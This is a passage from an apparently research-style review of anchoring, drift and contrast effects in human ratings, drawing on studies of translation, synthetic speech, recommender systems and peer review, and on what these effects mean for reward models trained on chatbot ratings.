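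A weight of 8% can shift individual ratings noticeably. Under the model, about 13% of people who rated cash 5 for ease of set-up then rated cheques differently than they otherwise would have. The effect is also estimated to lower the average cost rating of cheques from 3.86 to 3.65, because cheques came after cash, which people rated highly. That estimate depends heavily on the model being right, since the survey always placed cheques straight after cash. The eight items also appeared together on one screen, where people could see their earlier ratings, so the effect may be weaker when raters see one item at a time.

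### Drift and careless repetition

A rater who feels generous for half an hour will give a run of high scores, which will appear in the regression as assimilation. If a rater's general level drifts slowly with a standard deviation of *d*, measured in standard deviations of their scores, the drift adds about *d*² to the coefficient. A drift of 0.17 would produce the whole coefficient of 0.030. For someone whose scores on a 100-point slider have a standard deviation of 25, that is about four points. Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect of position in the batch, which is evidence against a trend common to all workers but not against moods that differ between them.

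This kind of drift does occur. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A jump of that size would add less than 0.01 to the coefficient, so the swings would have to be larger or more frequent to explain the translation result.

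Scores can also depend on an item's position in the list. Hitczenko (2017), in *Battery Order Effects on Relative Ratings in Likert Scales*, used three years of the same payments survey and found that items tended to get lower ratings when they appeared later. When two items swapped places between the top and bottom of the list, the chance that one would outscore the other changed by 5 to 9 percentage points. The 2013 model had no term for position, so some of the anchoring it estimated may have been a position effect.

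Comparing ratings that are further apart can help separate drift from anchoring. If only the previous score matters, its influence should fade almost immediately, whereas a mood lasts for many items. In the film data, the correlation between neighbouring ratings was about 0.08 higher than in the shuffled data. If raters anchored only on the previous rating, this excess should fall to about 0.006 for ratings two apart, but the researchers' fitted curve still gives more than 0.05. They interpret this as long-lasting anchoring, but runs of taste or mood explain it at least as well.

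Bored raters also repeat their last answer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in the South African language Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last batches, most consistently for two of the students. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Longer runs would raise β<sub>1</sub> even if nobody compared one tweet with another.

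Repeated labels can even hide an effect in the other direction. In the event-ordering task, the coefficient was 0.198 for all workers but −0.511 after Mathur and colleagues removed those who had given every item the same label. Hitczenko's 2013 estimates hardly changed after removing the people who gave all eight items the same rating, about 100 to 230 for each characteristic (for cost, *w* went from 0.880 to 0.881). That doesn't exclude people who repeat ratings only some of the time. Carelessness probably explains much of the 0.192 for rejected translation workers, but little of the 0.030 for good ones, who had shown that they could tell damaged translations from intact ones.

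### Opposite effects in one coefficient

*Sequential biases on subjective judgments* reports that when people rated faces, each extra point they had given the previous face raised the next rating by 0.21 points, while a more attractive previous face lowered it.

Mathur and colleagues' equation includes the previous score but not the previous item's quality, so its coefficient mixes the effects of both. Suppose each extra point of the previous score raises the next score by *a*, and each extra point of the previous item's quality lowers it by *c*. The coefficient is then roughly *a* − *ck*, where *k* is the average rise in quality for each extra point of score. If *a* is 0.21, *c* is 0.25 and *k* is 0.7, the coefficient is 0.035, close to the figure for good translation workers. Adding the previous item's quality to the equation would help to separate the two effects.

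Raters may be more aware of the contrast. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. One said in an interview afterwards that, after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so scored the next texts lower. This is one person's impression, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. But it describes a change in how the text seemed, which a comparison might not remove.

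*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) replaces the previous score with the previous item's estimated quality and gives each rater a separate anchoring coefficient. The model also allows raters to get better or worse at telling items apart as they go. The paper applies it to data from 100 people who each smelled and rated ten odours. Some raters had coefficients above 1 in absolute value, which would be a very large effect, but the 95% intervals for those raters included zero. Ten items are too few to show which people anchor. Allowing for individual reactions to particular odours and for quirks of the individual scales improved the model's score for predictive accuracy by about 1,500 points, and adding the sequence effects improved it by another 14.

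## Experiments that change which items a rater sees

In a record of past ratings, anchoring is hard to tell apart from a rater's mood or a run of similar items. Experiments address this by randomly choosing which other items each rater sees, then comparing the groups' average scores for the same item. Random assignment spreads generous, tired and careless raters roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups are large enough and their averages still differ, the surrounding items are the likely cause. The design doesn't by itself show whether the surrounding items changed how good the shared item seemed or only which number raters picked for it.

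### Large circles after small ones

In the simplest experiment of this kind, Wang and Pananjady, in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed 50 online workers ten circles one at a time and had them put each into one of ten bins, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest. Half the workers saw five small circles and then five large ones. The other half saw the five large circles twice, in a new random order the second time. Workers could not change earlier answers, and their pay depended on accuracy.

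Both groups therefore finished on the same five large circles. With the bins numbered from 1 to 10, workers who had started with small circles gave these five an average score of 8.99, and workers who had started with large ones gave them 6.78. Each average comes from 125 scores, and the gap of 2.21 bins is far too big to be due to chance.

However, workers would have produced a gap like this just by following the instructions, which told them to judge each circle against the whole set of ten. The two groups had different sets. For someone who had seen five small circles, the large ones belonged in bins 6 to 10, which average 8. For someone who saw only large circles, they belonged evenly across all ten bins, which average 5.5. Workers who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore have produced a gap of 2.5. The experiment shows that people readily learn a scale from the items in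 front of them, but not that they do so when asked to apply a fixed standard, which labels such as "good" and "excellent" are supposed to provide.

The instructions can't explain some of the other results. The group that saw the large circles twice rated them 7.94 on average the first time and 6.78 the second, although each circle's correct place in the set was the same both times. In a separate test, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for different circles were closest together at the start. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared and the largest scored somewhat higher, which fits the idea that judges avoid extreme scores until they know the range.

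Another test compared workers' scores with their memory of the circles they had scored. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and the second smallest last. When asked at the end, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that didn't put the two circles in the right order. The three large circles in between had apparently pushed the last score down. Another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, so that the last circle should get the lower score, and 47 of them got both the scores and the comparison right.

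This is encouraging for pairwise comparisons, at least when raters see both items together. The other 25 workers in the harder group remembered the two circles the wrong way round, so comparing them from memory was no better than chance. Any two of the circles would have been easy to tell apart on the same page.

### Speech systems in better company

Rating synthetic speech is much closer to giving feedback on AI output than judging circles is. Listeners hear a machine's output and rate it on a labelled five-point scale, and researchers report the average, called a mean opinion score. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with an earlier test of 187 "systems", which included speech synthesisers from more than a decade and some recordings of real people. They then ran four new tests using only the top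 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, respectively.

They recruited 200 new listeners, all native English speakers, and allowed each to take part only once. To keep the sessions about equally long, they played more samples from each system in tests with fewer systems. Listeners heard two samples from each system in the 93-system test and 16 from each in the 11-system test.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original (top 11) | Largest drop in score |
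|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received a 1, the score for "very bad". When listeners heard only those 11 systems, many of their samples did. One system from 2011 dropped by 1.28 points, more than a quarter of the scale. Systems at the top of each group mostly kept their scores, and the biggest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook narrator.

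Even in the smallest test, however, listeners gave far more high scores than low ones, so they were not simply stretching their scores over the whole scale. They had not heard the bad systems in the experiment, so they must have brought some idea of good and bad speech with them, even though context moved their scores a long way.

Cooper and Yamagishi chose the systems by their original scores, so some had probably scored high by chance and would have dropped in any new test. That can't account for much of a 1.28-point drop, since an average of 304 ratings with a standard deviation of about one point has a standard error of about 0.06. A bigger concern is that the new listeners may have been stricter, and Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the 187-system test with them. But stricter listeners would have marked down the best systems as well. The system that lost 1.28 points in the smallest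 test also lost only 0.89 in the 23-system test, even though new listeners took both tests.

The increase from 2 to 25 significant differences, out of 55 possible pairs, is harder to judge. Sample size doesn't explain it, because the 93-system test found 11 significant differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi's Bonferroni correction might explain some of it, because it requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. If they applied it to every pair in a test, the threshold was about 300 times as strict in the original test, which had 17,391 pairs, as in the smallest test.

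Still, the increase makes sense, because a listener who has to fit both dreadful and excellent speech onto five points has little room to separate two excellent systems. The ranking of the top 11 systems changed considerably between tests, but only among systems that listeners had not clearly distinguished in the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers to keep the range of quality narrow if they want to detect small differences, and to expect the weakest systems to score low even when those systems are fairly good.

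Adding better systems also changes scores. For *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a long-running speech synthesis competition, and had people rate these beside four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three older systems stayed in the same order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. This is the same squeezing in reverse, because listeners needed the top of the scale for the newer systems. The tests were nine years apart, so some of the drop could reflect what listeners had got used to outside the laboratory. In a later paper, summarised in ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, the same researchers report four experiments in which scores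 changed with the presence of both worse and better systems.

A sample's role in a test can also affect its rating. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes a group of listeners who rated muffled recordings substantially lower when these served as the test's fixed low-quality "anchors" than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The likely reason is that the listeners had learned about the anchors in training, so they knew which sounds were meant to be bad. Only this group showed the effect clearly, and its members were well trained in spotting flaws but new to this kind of test.

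### Praise that depends on how the learner has been doing

People who train a learner by scoring it may also take context into account because they want to encourage progress. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, workers moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from an electric shock to treats.

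The dog actually followed a script. Depending on the worker's group, it behaved badly (straight through the green), acceptably (avoiding the green but taking a detour) or well (the shortest permitted route) on its first two walks. On the third walk it took the acceptable route in every group. The researchers then compared how the three groups scored the first step of that walk, which was the same for all workers.

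Workers gave this step an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good. They therefore rewarded or punished the same step depending on what came before it. MacGlashan and colleagues had also told workers at the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so expectations as well as experience may have caused the difference. If workers had been scoring only the change in behaviour, those whose dog had been good should have given the harshest scores, but the acceptable and good groups did not differ significantly.

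The researchers' explanation is that trainers score an action by how much it improves on the learner's current behaviour. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the value of behaving as the learner currently does. Suppose a bad walk is worth 20, an acceptable one 60 and a good one 90. The acceptable walk then has an advantage of +40 for a dog that currently walks badly, 0 for one that walks acceptably and −30 for one that walks well.

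Scores of this kind aren't really mistakes, since they let a trainer praise a half-right action at first and discourage it later, or stop praising something the learner has mastered. They cause trouble when an algorithm treats them as fixed measures of quality, as an older method called TAMER does. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that could unlearn a behaviour under TAMER once the trainer stopped praising it. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats each score as an advantage, which is a measure of how much better or worse an action is than what the learner currently tends to do.

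Training a reward model to predict ratings assumes, as TAMER does, that a score describes only the answer. People who rate chatbot answers usually don't see the model learn from their ratings, so they may have less reason to reward progress. But raters who know that their scores will improve the model, and have seen it get better, might start grading it more strictly on purpose.

### The missing experiment on chatbot answers

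As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment with chatbot answers, though two studies from that year come close. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either excellent or poor answers first, then have everyone rate the same middling ones.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, randomised what people read about a model instead of what they saw it do. Each of the 162 participants read a page about one of six chatbots, which described it accurately or as a stronger or weaker model than it was, and then used that chatbot. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap was smaller after three tasks but remained, even though the description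 made no difference to the quality of the work that people and chatbots produced together. These were ratings of a whole system, so they don't show how people would score individual answers. But they do suggest that a rater who knows which model wrote an answer brings a standard of comparison from outside the session.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can pick the better answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The last option is an absolute judgement, since it depends on whether either answer was good enough. The website chooses which models visitors see, so the strength of the previous pair they saw is close to random.

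Across 916,214 votes, a strong pair did not lead to more "both are bad" votes on the next pair, as it should have if it made that pair look worse. When the better model in the previous pair was rated 100 points higher on the site's scale, a gap at which the stronger of two models is expected to take about 64% of the points, the share of "both are bad" votes fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. When each voter was compared only with themselves, the share fell by 0.25 percentage points. This drop is statistically significant but tiny next to the average share of 17.1%, and it is in the direction of assimilation.

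The test is not very sensitive, because visitors write their own questions, may leave long gaps between votes, and can register disappointment in only one way. It might miss a shift that would turn a 5 into a 4 on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the direct experiment, in which people encounter stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

### Why the last item pulls and the whole set pushes

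The experiments with circles and speech found large shifts in ratings away from the surrounding items, while Mathur and colleagues found small shifts towards the previous score in translation ratings. The same rater can show both effects. The previous score pulls the next one closer, while a better set of items raises the rater's standard and lowers every score.

Suppose a rater's next score rises by 0.05 points for each point by which the previous answer is better than usual, and falls by 0.5 points for each point by which the average of the last 50 answers is better than usual. These weights are invented, but the first is about the size of the effect found in the translation data. If only the previous answer is two points better than usual, it raises the next score by 0.10. It also raises the 50-answer average by 0.04, which lowers the next score by 0.02, for a net rise of 0.08. If all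 50 answers are two points better than usual, the previous answer still raises the next score by 0.10, but the higher average lowers it by 1.00, for a net fall of 0.90.

A study that tracks scores from one item to the next in a shuffled batch will mostly detect assimilation, the pull toward the previous item, because the set stays nearly the same throughout. Contrast, the push away from the rest of the set, shows up mostly in experiments that replace the whole set. *Sequential effects in preference decision* reports a similar, older interpretation, in which assimilation comes from failing to separate an item from its neighbours and contrast comes from working out where the item falls among everything shown.

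The best direct evidence that the two effects coexist still comes from the face ratings in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*. Ringtone ratings also showed both effects, and the pull toward the previous rating was much weaker when people received feedback after each judgement. That makes sense if people rely on their last answer because they are unsure how to use the scale.

This account predicts that a single item has its strongest contrast effect early in a session, when it makes up much of what the rater has seen. Brewer and Chapman's result fits, since they found contrast only for the first item people rated. The translation data fit less well, because the pull towards the previous score was strongest in the first third of a batch, when contrast should have done most to cancel it. Uncertain raters may rely so heavily on their last score that the contrast effect is hard to see,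 but no experiment has tested this by varying the previous item and the wider set separately.

Earlier items also affect raters differently when each rater sees the items in a separate order. Gailit and colleagues shuffled the texts separately for each annotator, and one annotator noticed giving lower scores after a run of subjective texts. They suggest that the different contexts explain some of the disagreement between annotators. Using more raters will average out these differences, but not the effect on ratings when the whole pool of answers improves.

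### Ratings gathered while models improve

Developers often collect ratings for months while the models that write the answers improve. Raters therefore see steadily better answers, and the experiments suggest that they would give the same answer a lower score later on.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with plenty of votes both early and late, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Harder questions don't seem to explain the increase, because the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy, single-question conversations in English.

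Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so someone who tracked only that rate would have concluded that chatbots had made no progress.

These data can't prove that better models caused the harsher votes. The models' average quality rose almost linearly over those 15 months, so anything else that grew over the same period would fit the data equally well. But individual voters did become harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had formed their standards by using chatbots elsewhere. If so, a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring new raters for each round, because they too will have been using better chatbots.

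Speech researchers may have seen a similar decline in scores. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The studies differed in many ways, including their listeners and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The effect on a reward model can be serious because the date of a rating is correlated with the model that wrote the answer. Suppose raters give a 4 to an answer that just meets their standard, and one point more for every 10 points of quality above it. In January, the answers' average quality is 50 out of 100, and the raters' standard is also 50. By June, the average quality has risen to 70 and the standard to 60. A January answer of quality 60 gets a 5, while a better June answer, of quality 65, gets a 4.5. The average score rises from 4 to 5, but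 it would have risen to 6 if the standard had stayed at 50.

A reward model trained on both months will undervalue by one point whatever distinguishes June's answers from January's, such as a new way of laying out explanations. Collecting more ratings won't help, because every June answer's rating is lowered by the same amount. Subtracting each month's average score makes things worse, because it also removes the real improvement. The January answer is then 1 point above its month's average, while the better June answer is 0.5 points below its own. To separate a change in the answers from a change in the raters, developers need to have some of the same answers rated in both months.

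A late round of ratings can also exaggerate differences. If every candidate answer is good and raters spread their scores out to separate them, as the listeners did with the top 11 speech systems, a small flaw may lower an answer's score by a full point. A reward model that learns from the size of scores will then penalize that flaw more than one that lowered a score by half a point in an earlier batch of more mixed quality.

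Chen and colleagues note that harsher ratings are not always an error. A developer who wants to know what users will accept today should trust June's scores and regard January's as out of date. For a developer training towards a fixed standard, the same shift is a source of error. The usual dataset suits neither purpose because it pools both months and treats a 5 from January as equivalent to a 5 from June.

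## Experiments that show the rater a score

The listeners who heard only good speech had to work out for themselves what a 5 should mean. Many rating tasks make this easier by showing people a number, such as the score given to an example or a model's predicted score. Researchers can change that number without changing the item, so they can measure fairly directly how much it affects ratings.

### A standard reply worth 100

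Santhanam and colleagues had 77 online workers rate chatbot replies to test the effect of showing them a standard reply valued at 100. Each worker rated 50 sets of replies for readability (whether the reply is fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fits the conversation). About half the workers, chosen at random, saw the standard reply. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen, while others had a separate screen for each.

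Workers who saw the standard reply gave higher scores. With both questions on one screen, the average was 58.92 without the standard reply and 72.94 with it. With one question per screen, the averages were 61.25 and 69.02. Readability scores rose more than coherence scores, by about 18 points compared with 10 in the one-screen layout.

Workers who can type any number have to choose their own scale, and a standard reply with a score of 100 gives them one. Someone who would otherwise have scored out of 50 now scores out of roughly 100, so the higher averages don't show that the replies seemed any better. Similarly, the workers who sorted circles spread them over ten bins because the instructions told them to.

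The averages also depend on very few people. Santhanam and colleagues split the workers by how long they took, and the standard reply made little difference among the 50 who finished faster than average. Their scores averaged 71.19 against 73.53 in the one-screen layout and 61.96 against 64.02 in the other. Almost the whole effect came from the 27 slower workers. In the one-screen layout, seven slow workers without a standard reply averaged 39.65, and if they had scored like the faster workers, the 14-point gap would have shrunk to about 2. (Two of the paper's tables disagree about how many workers were slow, but only these counts reproduce the overall averages.) The split is not a clean test, because workers weren't assigned to be fast or slow. Still, the 14-point gap is a shaky estimate of anchoring because it depends on seven people who were free to choose their own scale.

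Santhanam and colleagues were at least as interested in agreement between raters, because Novikova and colleagues had reported in 2018 that a reference worth 100 made ratings more consistent and considered this an advantage of the method. Santhanam and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters.

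| Layout | Quality | Agreement without standard reply | Agreement with standard reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | Readability | 0.74 | 0.921 |
| Both questions on one screen | Coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| One question per screen | Readability | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| One question per screen | Coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 |

Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other. The figure of 0.151 is oddly low, since a similar group reached 0.76 on the same quality when the two questions appeared on the same screen. Each of those groups had only 18 workers, so a few with unusual scales could have lowered the figure, and the jump to 0.727 probably overstates the effect of the standard reply.

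### Agreement without accuracy

A standard reply can harmlessly raise agreement by giving all raters the same unit. They are no better at telling good replies from bad ones, but their scores are easier to combine.

The text of the standard reply could do more damage, because raters who see it may start scoring replies by how closely they resemble it. A reply that takes the conversation in a different but equally good direction would then lose marks from everyone, and the raters would agree because they were all making the same mistake.

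Some invented numbers show how far agreement and accuracy can come apart. Divide the variance of a score into *Q*, which reflects real quality, *S*, which comes from errors that all the raters share, and *N*, which comes from errors peculiar to one rater. Then

agreement = (*Q* + *S*) / (*Q* + *S* + *N*)

accuracy of an average of *n* raters = *Q* / (*Q* + *S* + *N*/*n*)

where accuracy means the share of the variance that reflects real quality. Without a standard reply, let *Q* be 4, *S* be 0 and *N* be 4, which gives an agreement of 0.50. Now suppose that the standard reply halves the individual errors to 2 but introduces shared errors of 2. Agreement rises to 0.75. A single rater's score is exactly as accurate as before, at 0.50, and the average of 20 raters gets much worse, falling from 0.95 to 0.66.

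The formula for agreement counts shared errors as quality, so no agreement figure can show which of the two has increased. Telling them apart requires independent knowledge of the replies. Researchers can get this by deliberately spoiling a few replies, as in the translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed. The table is therefore compatible both with Novikova's view that a reference improves ratings and with the suspicion that it only anchors the raters.

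Santhanam and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text, because workers saw either both or neither. They planned further conditions to separate the two. One simple version would give the standard reply a value of 50 for some workers and 100 for others. If the number only sets the unit, the first group's scores should be half as high, and both groups should rank the replies in the same order. If the number has no influence, both groups should give the same scores. Showing the text without a number would show the effect of the text alone.

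### Predicted ratings

Research on recommender systems avoids the problem of units because the displayed number is on the same fixed scale that people use to rate. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, had users of a film site re-rate films. According to *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, people mostly repeated their earlier rating when they saw no prediction. When the site displayed a "prediction" one point above or below that rating, they tended to move towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

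These users were trying to remember how much they had liked a film, and the prediction may have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore had people rate something they had just seen. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before rating it, most of them read a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, attributed to a recommender system. Some saw the prediction before the episode and others after it, and a control group saw none. Each of the seven groups had about 30 people.

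Adomavicius later summarised the results in a talk, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*. People who saw 4.5 rated the show higher than people who saw 1.5, and seeing the number before or after watching made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that a high prediction works by making people notice the better jokes, because that effect should be strongest when they see the prediction in advance. However, people who saw the number afterwards could still have thought back to the scenes that fitted it.

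A further experiment used jokes so that each person could give many ratings. People rated 50 jokes, and a real recommender system used these ratings to predict how they would rate other jokes. The researchers showed them the predictions after raising or lowering some by up to 1.5 points. Ratings rose linearly with the displayed number, by about 0.35 points for each point added. On average, ratings were 0.53 points above the system's original prediction when the researchers had raised it by 1.5 points, and 0.53 below when they had lowered it by 1.5.

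That is a strong effect compared with the previous item's score, which got about 8% of the weight in Hitczenko's payments survey and had a coefficient of only 0.03 among good translation workers. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap of this size makes sense. A prediction looks like information about the item being rated, unlike the rater's previous score, which was for a different item, so giving it some weight isn't obviously a mistake.

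The pull matters most when the human ratings are there to check the model. Suppose a rater's own opinion is *q*, the model's displayed score is *m*, and the rater moves 35% of the way towards it:

recorded score = *q* + 0.35(*m* − *q*)

The gap between the recorded score and the model's score is then 0.65 times the gap between the rater's real opinion and the model's score. A model that overrates an answer by 2 points appears to overrate it by 1.3. If developers measure squared error, the model's error looks 58% smaller than it is. If they retrain the model on the recorded scores, about a third of the original error remains after training that should have removed it. Adomavicius and colleagues warn of the same loop in recommender systems, where biased ratings make the system look more accurate than it is and then become its next input.

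According to the talk's account of the second experiment, people who saw an unaltered prediction for a television show gave much the same ratings on average as people who saw none. Real predictions could still have biased individual ratings. A system that is right on average still overrates some shows and underrates others, so the pulls towards its predictions could cancel out in the average. They would still inflate the measured agreement between people and the system.

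The figure of 0.35 is an average, and *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) suggests that the anchoring effect varies considerably between people and between items, which would make it hard to subtract from the ratings afterwards.

### Predictions without digits

Part of the anchoring effect seems to come from how easily people can transfer a displayed number to their own rating. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues compared several ways of displaying a prediction and found that graphics biased ratings less than numbers did, although no design removed the bias. They conclude that a match between the displayed scale and the response scale is one cause of the effect but not the only one. These results fit neither extreme in the dispute over what an anchor changes, because graphics should have no effect if people only copied digits,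 and the format should matter little if the prediction changed only their opinion of the item.

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, tested anchoring without numbers. Participants rated a hidden quality by placing a handle on an unmarked slider. A coloured band showed where the true quality might lie. Every point in the band was equally likely and closer ratings earned more money, so the best answer was always the middle of the band. Some participants saw a suggested rating at the very top of the slider, and others saw one at the very bottom. A third set saw the average rating their own small group had given in the previous round, which used a different band.

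The suggestion at the top raised ratings by about 3% of the band's width, compared with people who saw no suggestion. The one at the bottom had no detectable effect. The group average pulled ratings about 8% of the way from the best answer towards itself, mostly when the average was too high. These effects are small, but the screen made the best answer almost explicit, and the suggestions were unrelated to it. A rater who is unsure whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5 could be swayed far more.

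The sitcom experiment had the opposite asymmetry. The low number significantly lowered ratings compared with the control group's, but the high number didn't raise them. Perhaps the show was good enough that 1.5 was further from people's real opinion than 4.5 was. These studies don't support a general rule that either high or low anchors are stronger.

### Numbers that people have reason to distrust

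Some people in the sitcom experiment read that the recommender system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, those shown a prediction of 4.5 did not give significantly higher ratings than those shown 1.5. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and so is not merely a reaction to a number. The evidence is suggestive, but each group had about 30 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a smaller effect. Finding a clear effect in one pair of groups but not in another also doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

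Users of the film site also noticed when it manipulated its predictions. In Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, Joseph Konstan, who worked on the film experiments, said that deceiving users gains a system some influence in the short term but loses their trust in the long term.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that tested whether scientific reviewers anchor on their own first score when they revise it. The 108 participants had doctorates or were studying for one, and all had recent publications in computer science. Each reviewed the same invented paper in a half-hour video call. Half saw an animated chart in which the paper's method clearly beat the existing one (2.63 against 2.21 on a five-point scale). The other half saw the chart frozen on a frame where the method barely did better, at 2.23. After this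 second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover that the chart had failed to play, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their review.

In an ordinary review, someone who keeps a low score after the authors correct a mistake may be punishing them for having made it. The frozen chart was a technical fault, so it gave reviewers no such reason to keep their scores low. The corrected paper was also identical to the one the other group had seen from the start. Any remaining gap between the groups' scores would therefore suggest anchoring.

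Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the revised scores and those of the group with the working chart. The chart most affected the score for how well the evidence supported the conclusions. Reviewers with the frozen chart first gave an average evidence score of 1.91 out of 4, then raised it to 2.39, compared with 2.35 in the other group. Their average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the other group. The researchers also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer with the working chart gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer who had revised, counting ties as half. This was 0.50 for the overall score and 0.49 for the evidence score, where 0.50 would mean no difference.

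However, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for the overall score runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes 0.59, the figure before anyone revised. The gap between the groups could therefore have been as large after revision as before. The frozen chart had lowered overall scores by only about half a point, which left little for an anchor to preserve. The evidence score is more informative because its interval, from 0.38 to 0.59, excludes the starting value of 0.64. The reviewers did not simply stick to their first judgement, but they could still have adjusted too little. Among reviewers who lacked confidence in their review, those who saw the frozen chart ended up about half a point lower overall than those who didn't, as anchoring would predict, but there were only 13 such reviewers in each group.

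Only 15 of the 54 reviewers with the frozen chart changed their overall score, but the comparison group suggests that most of these reviewers had little reason to change it. A low revision rate alone is therefore not enough to show anchoring.

An AI rater who sees a model's score is in a rather different position from these reviewers, whose anchor was their own number. They had written reasons for that number, and the experimenter then told them that it rested on a broken chart. Other people's scores may have more influence. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of other, fictitious reviewers. They also cite a randomised trial at a large conference, which found no herding in reviewers' discussions. Changing one's mind after a colleague disagrees isn't necessarily a bias, since the colleague may have noticed something the reviewer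 missed.

### People who check a model's work

Watching a system fail may not weaken its influence on people, although being told that it is unreliable may. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online annotators check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, annotators saw a figure "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors. The first three figures were all correct for half the annotators and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of them wrong.

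The early suggestions made no meaningful difference. Annotators who had started with three wrong figures accepted later errors about as often as those who had started with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table afresh. People may also have missed many of the errors, in which case they had no reason to trust the system less. They caught 82% of the figures with altered digits but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

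Annotators' existing attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation, and those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Unlike the comparison of early suggestions, this is a correlation, so something else about these people might explain it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators had no clear effect.

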